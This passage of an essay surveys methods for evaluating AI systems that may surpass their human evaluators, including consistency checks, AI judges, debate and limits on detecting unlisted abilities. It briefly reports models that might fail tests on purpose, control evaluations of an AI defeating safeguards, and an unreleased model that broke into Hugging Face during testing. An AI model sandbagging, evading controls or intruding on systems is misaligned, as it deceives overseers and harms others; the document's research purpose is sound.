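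Even flawed human labels can help show that a system is more accurate than the people who wrote them. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) compare an upper limit on the labellers' average accuracy with a lower limit on the system's accuracy. The upper limit comes from how often the labellers agree with each other. If two people are each right 90% of the time, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least 81% of the time and must agree at least that often. So if labellers typically agree on only 81% of items, their average accuracy can't be much above 90%. The lower limit is how often the system agrees with the labellers' pooled verdict, which under certain assumptions is no higher than the system's true accuracy. If the system's lower limit is above the labellers' upper limit, the system is more accurate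 than the average labeller.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had labelled each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average labeller could be right at most 90.4% of the time, and a model called SemBERT agreed with the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. The researchers were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT beat the average labeller.

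The method assumes that when the pooled label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The system that agrees with the radiologists on every scan violates this assumption, since it is right on 98% of scans and repeats their mistakes on the other 2%. Systems trained on human labels may well learn human mistakes, so the assumption is doubtful for many systems people would want to test. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a small set of items with known answers, if any exist.

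The method can show only that a system is better than the average labeller, who may be much worse than the best one. It also can't measure how much better the system is. The perfect cancer detector agrees with the radiologists 98% of the time, and it could agree more often only by repeating some of their mistakes.

### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so at least one of these forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

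Software engineers have used this idea since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that testers at Meta, NASA and Google have adopted it. A tester who doesn't know the shortest route between two cities can still check that adding a road to the map never makes the program's route longer.

Fluri and colleagues applied the method to systems that may be better than their evaluators. They began with Leela Chess Zero, an engine much stronger than any human, which rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They changed positions in ways that should not affect the rating and counted how often it shifted by more than 0.25.

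| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% |
| Play the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% |

Such failures were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Someone who barely knows the rules can see that the two ratings conflict. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

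The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old. When GPT-4 estimated the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite, the sum missed 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, GPT-4 failed 59% of the time, hardly better than GPT-3.5-turbo. In an experiment with the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 people whom it would have released if their records had been worse.

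A contradiction proves that a system has made a mistake, but it is less clear whether a system that avoids contradictions is accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) investigated this by measuring how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each that pays $1 if that party wins, collect $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1. The researchers ran ten kinds of check on a range of models, then compared the results with the forecasts' accuracy.

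More consistent models tended to forecast better. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between overall consistency and accuracy was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers measured inconsistency. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the link between consistency and accuracy may exist partly because better models are better at both. The correlation varied a great deal between individual checks. It was 0.92 on the market questions for one check on conditional probabilities, but −0.36 on the news questions for the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

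A forecaster can also be consistent but useless. For example, one that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) found that one small language model looked 6.6 times as coherent as another largely because it hardly ever committed to an answer. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. Training for accuracy may improve consistency, however. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training models on how their forecasts turned out also reduced their contradictions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) aims only to make related forecasts agree without losing accuracy.

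The easier consistency checks are now saturating, as benchmarks do. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for probabilities that should fit together, such as the overall chance of an event and its chance under each possible cause. Nearly all the models passed the simplest checks. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with a typical mismatch of about two or three percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Evaluators can write more complicated checks, but a perfectly consistent forecaster could still be anywhere from mediocre to superhuman.

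Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Evaluators can use them to rank forecasters now, then compare that ranking with the forecasters' actual accuracy in 2028.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses disagreements between systems to rule out some combinations of scores. If two systems answer the same 100 questions and disagree on 30, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 30. Together they therefore have at most 170 correct answers out of 200, an average accuracy of at most 85%. But the calculation is the same whichever system is better, so when a superhuman system disagrees with an ordinary one, the evaluator knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

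### Specialists who can rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator has one answer that is definitely wrong. Let q be the share of questions in this second group on which the system avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. Then

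estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose each of 300 questions has four possible answers, and the system picks the ruled-out answer 30 times. The specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong answers to a question, so the specialists catch about a third of the system's mistakes. If they caught 30, the system probably made about 90, which puts its accuracy at about 70%. The formula gives the same result, since q is 0.9 and 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

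The estimate is noisier than one from a full answer key. Its standard error in this example is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 questions with known answers. The evaluator would need nearly four times as many questions to get the same precision.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on existing benchmarks, mostly with the small model GPT-5-nano.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out answers | Estimate that also uses some correct answers |
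|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |

The estimates were reasonably close, though GPQA is a small benchmark and its figures are uncertain. The method did much worse when the system had to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The system's accuracy was about 19% when checked against known answers, but the estimate from ruled-out answers was 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. With so many possible wrong answers, ruling out one exposes few of the system's mistakes.

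The researchers generated the exclusions in these experiments from the benchmarks' answer keys, without specialists, so the results confirm that the arithmetic works but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. Yin and colleagues suggest that existing methods for noisy labels could help with unreliable specialists.

Specialists' errors matter a great deal when the system is better than they are, because they bring back Manheim's problem in a worse form. Suppose an oncologist rules out cancer for a patient whose tumour no human can see. If the system correctly answers "cancer", it has chosen a ruled-out answer, which the formula counts as evidence of several mistakes. If 2% of the exclusions are wrong, the formula estimates a perfect system's accuracy at 94% when there are four possible answers and only 70% when there are 16.

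The method can show that a system is better than any single specialist at questions that cross several fields. But an evaluator could find the correct answer to each question by asking every specialist, because exactly one of them would say yes. The method therefore saves specialists' time, but it can't show that a system knows more than all of them together.

### AI judges and debate

Evaluators increasingly use one language model to grade another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that either pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. This is cheap and works for essays, advice and other responses that have no answer key. If the judge is more capable than the people using it, it might also detect things they would miss.

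Judges are good at noticing obvious faults. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models from four companies and found that they chose a complete answer over one that broke off early between 88% and 100% of the time. Subtler comparisons are harder. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that one small judge trained for the job was right about 80% of the time.

Both papers also found biases in the judges. In *Judging the Judges*, an answer's style influenced the verdict far more than the order the two answers appeared in. Three of the models preferred longer answers, while Claude preferred concise ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (now well behind the frontier), were prone to several of them. Changing the instructions can help, and one change made Claude's verdicts 11.5 percentage points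 more accurate.

Before correcting a judge's preference, an evaluator has to know that it is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a collection of summaries in which people gave the longer ones higher marks, with a correlation of 0.79. Removing the LLM judge's preference for length made its rankings worse. An evaluator who doesn't know which answers are better can't tell whether a preference for longer ones makes a judge more or less accurate.

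Statistical corrections also require some answers whose correctness is already known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's accuracy. As a simple illustration, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 69% of a system's answers, the system's accuracy is (69 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 70%. The evaluator has to measure those error rates on the known answers. When the questions are beyond people, the evaluator has to assume that the rates measured on easier questions still apply.

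A judge may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges' reasons with the ones people gave and found that even the best models scored only about 0.4 for agreement. OpenAI's small model o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than another judge whose verdicts were about as accurate. Comparing reasons is useful for finding judges that guess well from superficial clues, but it would be misleading for a judge with superhuman insight, because any reason that people had missed would lower its score, as the invisible tumours did.

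Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time will reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites work by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who found that a judge gives higher marks to a model whose mistakes resemble its own, and that frontier models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that automated feedback is more prone to correlated errors when it depends less on independent evidence.

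Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to use stronger systems. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and the judge decides who won. Suppose they disagree about whether 500 pages of company accounts hide a loss. One points to a page that leaves out a debt, the other has to explain the omission, and the judge needs to read only that page. The proposal draws an analogy with the theory of computation, where a judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by inspecting a single answer. If two perfect debaters argue in front of that judge, the judge can settle all the problems in PSPACE, which probably contains much harder ones.

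Debate could therefore detect superiority, since a judge might recognize an answer as better without having been able to find it or grade it alone. This works only if the argument comes down to something the judge can check. The cancer detector may rely on a faint pattern across the whole scan and have nothing to point to that a radiologist would recognize. Real debaters are also imperfect, and the one with the wrong answer may argue better. Mahran also mentions a model by Joshua Engels and colleagues, which predicts that oversight is less likely to succeed as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens.

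### Groups of things an evaluator cannot tell apart

A radiologist who can't see a tumour has to give that scan the same verdict as a healthy one. Mahran builds a general theory of evaluation on this observation. Every evaluator, human or AI, sorts the things it examines into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mahran calls these groups together a partition. Because an evaluator's verdicts depend only on what it perceives, it has to give every member of a group the same verdict.

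Four worked solutions to a sum each have valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. One evaluator reads only the final answers and another reads only the reasoning.

| Solution | Group for the evaluator who reads answers | Group for the evaluator who reads reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, answer 3 | 3 | Valid |
| Flawed reasoning, answer 3 | 3 | Flawed |
| Valid reasoning, answer 8 | 8 | Valid |
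| Flawed reasoning, answer 8 | 8 | Flawed |

Mahran uses what he calls an echo test to compare an evaluator with the system being tested. The evaluator sends the system a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution. An evaluator that reads only final answers will accept any solution with the answer 3 as an echo of any other solution with that answer.

A system that can't tell a 3 from an 8 has to treat a valid solution ending in 3 the same as one ending in 8, so it fails on at least one of them. A system that reads only final answers and one that also follows the reasoning can both pass every time, so the evaluator can't distinguish between them.

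Passing therefore shows that a system can distinguish everything the evaluator can. A system that makes far finer distinctions would also pass, so the result gives only a lower bound on what the system can tell apart. Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would reveal more about which distinctions the system draws, provided that every set of acceptable replies contains at least one reply. If an evaluator reads only the answers to sums, setting longer sums would not help them find out whether the system follows the reasoning.

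Adding an evaluator who reads the reasoning would help. That evaluator also sorts the four solutions into only two groups, but the two evaluators together can tell all four apart. A third evaluator who reads only answers would add nothing, however careful that person was. This is why a varied panel can distinguish more solutions than its best member can, while several copies of one AI judge can distinguish no more than one copy. An automatic proof checker is similarly useful because it separates valid from flawed reasoning even when the people using it can follow neither.

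The theory also explains why some substitutes for an answer key work. Today's radiologist can't tell the scan with the invisible tumour from a healthy scan, but a doctor who examines the patient a year later can tell the two cases apart. Similarly, an evaluator who can't tell a good forecast from a bad one may still be able to tell whether two forecasts contradict each other.

A floor can still show that a system is superior, provided the evaluator can perceive the outcome that matters, such as who won a game of chess. Mahran's result limits what evaluators can learn about the distinctions a system draws, and drawing distinctions is different from doing a task well. For example, a system that copies its input passes every echo test but may be unable to add.

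The proofs depend on idealized assumptions. One is that evaluators distinguish two things either perfectly or not at all, whereas a real radiologist may have a faint suspicion that they differ. Another is that the system has no memory of earlier questions and always gives the same reply to the same input. If it instead replies at random, it has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both members of a pair it can't tell apart, and repeating the pair five times reduces this to less than one in a thousand. The guarantee that a system with coarser perception will fail also assumes that the evaluator tries every input, which is impossible for anything as varied as language.

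The biggest difficulty in applying the theory to language models is that they can copy. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word counts as distinguishing every prompt from every other, so an echo test would almost never show that it draws coarser distinctions than its evaluator. Mahran accepts this and says that such a model's wrong answers are failures of competence. The theory therefore explains little about what today's models can't do. Its claim about evaluators requires much less, only that a judge who perceives no difference between a good answer and a better one has no basis for giving the better one a higher mark.

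## What test results show about abilities nobody thought to test

Even evaluators who could grade every answer perfectly would learn only about the tasks they set. Success shows that a system can do a task, unless it cheated or had memorized the answer, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or a few more attempts.

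*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. Testers using the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows they gave it. (A buffer overflow is a bug that lets an attacker write data into parts of a computer's memory that should be off limits.) Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% of the bugs on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

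Going from 5% to 71% is a gain of about 3.8 units on the Rasch scale. The best systems gained 3.2 units on FrontierMath in nine months. The comparison is rough because the two tests measure different things, but it suggests that better tools can sometimes matter as much as nine months of progress in the models.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities (the least it can do) but not an upper bound (the most it can do), because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have got the system's best performance. More training or a new way of interacting with the system might turn a failure into a success. A system can also pick up skills from its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every step of a dangerous task might manage the whole task after reading a few examples. Some systems might fail on purpose if they detect that they are being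 tested.

Lower bounds are also less informative than they look. A system that answers 60% of a sample of questions correctly will probably answer about 60% of similar questions correctly. But real tasks don't come from the same set, and a system with more freedom than the test allowed might do much better. Developers therefore know that their security measures must cover more than the system has demonstrated, but they don't know how much more.

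Even so, people are rightly sure that a pocket calculator cannot write a sonnet, and that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis. They can be sure about the calculator because an engineer can explain exactly what it does. Nobody can explain GPT-2 that way, but many people have used it for years without seeing anything close to such a proof. Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failed test is not strong evidence on its own, so a long and varied series of failures could still be strong evidence.

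### Allowing for what a test missed

Developers can leave a margin of safety by assuming a system is more capable than it appeared. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI commits to treating a single round of testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

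OpenAI applied this approach to its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. By September 1 it had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

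OpenAI's caution was justified, but it was watching for an ability it had already defined. Evaluators can't set a margin for an ability they haven't thought of, because they have no scale on which to measure it. Margins are hard to set even for hacking. A margin wide enough to cover a jump from 5% to 71% would probably have classed many harmless models as dangerous.

Another reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that, to assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to know only what an attacker could get a system to do, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. If evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of a system, and they fail, attackers should fail as well. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, and they can train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals the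 model or its developer publishes it. They also can't easily find out how skilled a hostile government's experts are.

METR published guidelines in March 2024 for estimating what moderate extra effort would achieve without making all of it. Evaluators first examine why the model failed. If a bug cut off its instructions, or it refused for ethical reasons, they fix the problem or count the attempt as a success. If it misunderstood a difficult technical concept, they try to improve its performance on practice tasks, then count any similar failures on the final test as real. Some failures fall in between, such as when a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might hurt on others.

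At the end of METR's procedure, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet tried the whole procedure when it wrote the guidelines, which it called informed guesses. The aim of not underestimating a model's full capabilities is now widespread, at least in written policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes it.

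A second team makes the results more credible, but it is still trying to raise the score on the same tasks. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a system acting on its own could use abilities that its evaluators never drew out. Further training can reveal some of these abilities when people have suitable examples, such as known security flaws. It can't do this reliably for a kind of flaw that no human has discovered, because there are no examples to train on.

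Developers also try to forecast dangerous abilities by testing weaker systems for precursors, which are simpler abilities they expect to appear first. If a model lacks the precursors, they assume that a somewhat more advanced model will still be safe. Barnett and Thiergart think this could go wrong in several ways. For example, the dangerous ability might follow its precursor before the next test, or both might appear together because the same improvement caused them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

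Poor results on easier tests can still provide some evidence of an upper bound on a model's abilities. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, companies had relied for a couple of years on the argument that a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. This is reasonable if a model can't gain the dangerous ability without also gaining the easier one. But Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Such a model need not be good at quizzes. If nobody has conceived of an ability, evaluators also don't know which easier abilities come before it.

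The argument also fails once models pass the easier tests. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies would have to argue instead that a model cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. Control evaluations test this claim by having people play an AI system trying to defeat its safeguards. Evaluators then don't need to show that the system lacks dangerous abilities, but the people playing it must think of whatever it might try.

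### How much an unsuccessful search shows

An unsuccessful search can be evidence that there is nothing to find, as Dellsén argued for rival scientific theories. His formula applies equally to undiscovered abilities:

P(none given none found) = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − f) × (1/a − 1))

Here a is the probability, before the search, that no such ability exists, and f is the probability that the search would have found such an ability if one existed.

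Dellsén's example uses a = 0.2 and f = 0.9. Applied to 1,000 AI systems, these values mean that 200 have no dangerous ability missing from the evaluators' list and 800 have one. A search with f = 0.9 exposes 720 of the 800 and misses 80. The evaluators therefore find nothing in 280 systems, 200 of which have no such ability, so the probability that a system has none when the search finds nothing is 200 ÷ 280, or 71%.

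| Chance of finding an ability that exists (f) | Systems in which the search finds nothing | Probability that such a system has no such ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 760 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 280 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 208 | 96% |

Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that failing to find an ability shows little when the search is weak. But if a good enough search finds nothing, that could be strong evidence that the ability is absent, even for someone who began by thinking it was probably there. Much of the disagreement about upper bounds is about how large f is.

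Evaluators can measure f, the share of abilities a search finds, for abilities they already know about by hiding some and searching for them. METR's guidelines suggest trying an evaluation on a "password-locked" model, one trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If evaluators who don't know the password uncover 95 out of 100 hidden abilities, f is about 0.95 for abilities of that kind.

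However, somebody had to think of those abilities in order to hide them. Suppose the same search would find only 10% of the abilities that nobody has conceived of (f = 0.1). If the probability that there is nothing to find starts at 20%, finding nothing would raise it to 83% with f = 0.95, but only to 22% with f = 0.1. An evaluator who measured f on familiar abilities and then used that value for unconceived ones would be badly overconfident.

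Comparing two searches can't show how many abilities neither search could find. Suppose a group of people finds 50 abilities in a system, an AI searcher finds 60, and 30 appear on both lists. The people found half of the AI searcher's 60, so if they also found half of all the system's abilities, the total would be 100. The two lists together contain 80, which would leave about 20 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the lists would look the same if there were another 100 abilities that neither search could find. An AI searcher trained mostly on human writing may well miss many of the same abilities that people miss.

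Dellsén thinks no algorithm can calculate f, but his rough indicators for scientific theories suggest that it is low here. A superhuman system's most unusual abilities may be far from everyday ways of thinking, and few people have much time to look for them. Before a model's release, only its developer and a few outsiders can study it, often for just weeks, and a newer model may replace it within months. The indicators can also help people judge whether one search is better than another.

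The other quantity, a, is also uncertain and depends on how broadly the evaluator describes the unlisted abilities. A capable system almost certainly has some unlisted ability, but it is less likely to have one that could kill thousands of people. As with the catch-all in science, nobody can inspect the unlisted possibilities to see how probable they are.

### Searching beyond the list

The simplest way to raise f is to let skilled people explore a system freely and follow up whatever seems odd. When they are looking for dangers, this is called red teaming. It is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, but Transformer reports that it could still measure improvements when several benchmarks were saturated. Explorers don't need to have thought of an ability beforehand, but they do need to notice it when it appears.

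Outsiders can find gaps in a developer's reasoning as well as in its tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. The report had listed the danger but not this way of reaching it, which people could understand once someone pointed it out.

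AI systems can search faster than people. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that Anthropic built to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic wanted it to match or exceed the combined findings of hundreds of participants in its bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. It compared the findings on its biological-weapons safeguards between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and counted the goal as completed in October. This is encouraging evidence about automated search, but Anthropic had told the system what to look for, and a failed safeguard is fairly easy to recognize.

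In 2025, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune tried a more open-ended search called automated capability discovery. One language model acted as a scientist and generated tasks for another model, looking for ones that differed from those it had already tried. The researchers reported finding thousands of abilities, and people's judgements agreed well with the automatic grading. With this method, a person doesn't have to think of each task, but a scientist model weaker than the system under test may be unable to produce tasks that test that system's most advanced abilities. A system could generate its own tests, but evaluators would then have to trust that those tests revealed what it could do.

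Monitoring real use lets evaluators learn from things users try that no tester planned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) revised the company's rules after it saw new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. For example, state media outlets and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's rules already prohibited this, so in that case monitoring revealed new ways of using familiar abilities. Another limitation is that monitoring customers can reveal a danger only after the model is in use.

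Developers can begin monitoring earlier, during training and testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. This is a good reason to monitor even models that seem harmless, since developers may have misjudged them.

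OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring program examines a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required. Examining internal activity can catch things that a model's answers don't reveal, but somebody has to decide what counts as concerning.

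The researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero showed that studying a system's internals can also reveal things nobody had thought of. In principle, this kind of research could also provide upper bounds, since Barnett and Thiergart's argument concerns methods that rely on observed behaviour. Someone who fully understood a language model could say what it was unable to do, as an engineer can for a calculator, but no one understands a frontier model that well. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says that understanding an advanced system this way would take a formidable effort in each subject, although automated methods might help.

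### Recognizing an ability when it appears

A search also fails if it turns up an ability that nobody recognizes. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness helps separate abilities people could come to understand from those they could not. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of outputs, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

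Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The two conditions are

novel: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

learnable: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next, while one who stops will eventually meet something harder to predict. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but it stops being novel once the observer knows how random it is. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of static, it continues to surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

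The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them. A mouse could never understand them, and a superintelligent alien might understand them immediately but find nothing new.

People can learn to predict a novel ability they had not conceived of, but an inconceivable one stays unpredictable to them however many examples they see. If people's predictions of a system's next action improve from 55% correct after ten examples to 80% after fifty, they are learning something. Hughes and colleagues consider the Go program AlphaGo open-ended for people because human players improved their results against it by studying its play, even though it kept finding new strategies that beat them.

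People may also fail to learn because there is too much to remember. Hughes and colleagues describe someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles and eventually forgets the earlier ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the next article on calculus. Similarly, people might find each step of the 17.4-million-line proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis easy to follow, but the whole proof too long to hold in mind.

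People can detect an ability they don't understand from its results, as they do with chess programs. The hardest abilities to find are those that people cannot learn to predict and that don't affect anything people already measure. For these, f may be close to zero. Hughes and colleagues think developers should build only systems that help people understand what the systems create, which would make such abilities less likely to go unnoticed. That is a sensible aim for designers, but an evaluator still has to find out whether an existing system meets it.

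### What developers do about unlisted abilities

Developers' safety frameworks mostly consist of a list of dangerous capabilities, ways to test for them and safeguards that apply once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability had to meet five criteria to be tracked, including being measurable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduced "Research Categories" for risks that did not yet meet the criteria. These could cover dangers that OpenAI suspected but could not measure, but not dangers it did not suspect. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

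OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers legal requirements in California and the European Union. It differs in several ways from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July.

| | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
|---|---|---|
| Listed dangers | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Known and new kinds of chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
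| How other dangers can join the list | OpenAI reviews "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm | The listed threats are a minimum, and Anthropic must report its criteria for choosing threats |
| Warnings that don't depend on a named ability | Incidents and monitoring after release | Incidents and monitoring are separate; one threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress |
| Outside help | Feedback from experts, industry bodies and governments | Feedback from outsiders, and a formal review in some cases |

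OpenAI's "foreseeable" risks exclude, by definition, any that nobody can foresee, although its monitoring might still uncover one. Anthropic's policy makes it easier for outsiders to argue that a danger is missing, because the company has to explain how it chose the others. Neither approach ensures that anyone will think of the missing danger. Anthropic's August risk report made eight claims about misalignment, one of which was that its threat modelling (its account of how harm could happen) was sufficient. The evidence for such a claim can only be as good as the search for other threats.

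The more unusual part of Anthropic's policy is a threshold based on the pace of progress. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI is improving, or is about to improve, at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if effective computing scale normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth, since two years' progress would fit into one. Evaluators could notice this acceleration without naming any new ability, but they could miss a dangerous ability that appeared while overall progress continued at its usual rate.

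Measuring the overall pace of progress requires tests that can still detect improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system it called Model 2, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to use another general measure, perplexity, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a safety threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to write harder questions. A better score shows that a model has learned something about text, but not what it can now do. A model can also gain abilities from later training without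 getting better at predicting text.

Both companies also want developers to make a broader argument that a system is safe. Anthropic recommends this because it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become as rigorous as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, but says this is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

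A developer making such an argument could report how it searched for unlisted abilities and how often the same search found abilities that people had deliberately hidden. A regulator would then have an estimate of f for familiar kinds of ability, and could ask the developer why that estimate should hold for unfamiliar kinds.
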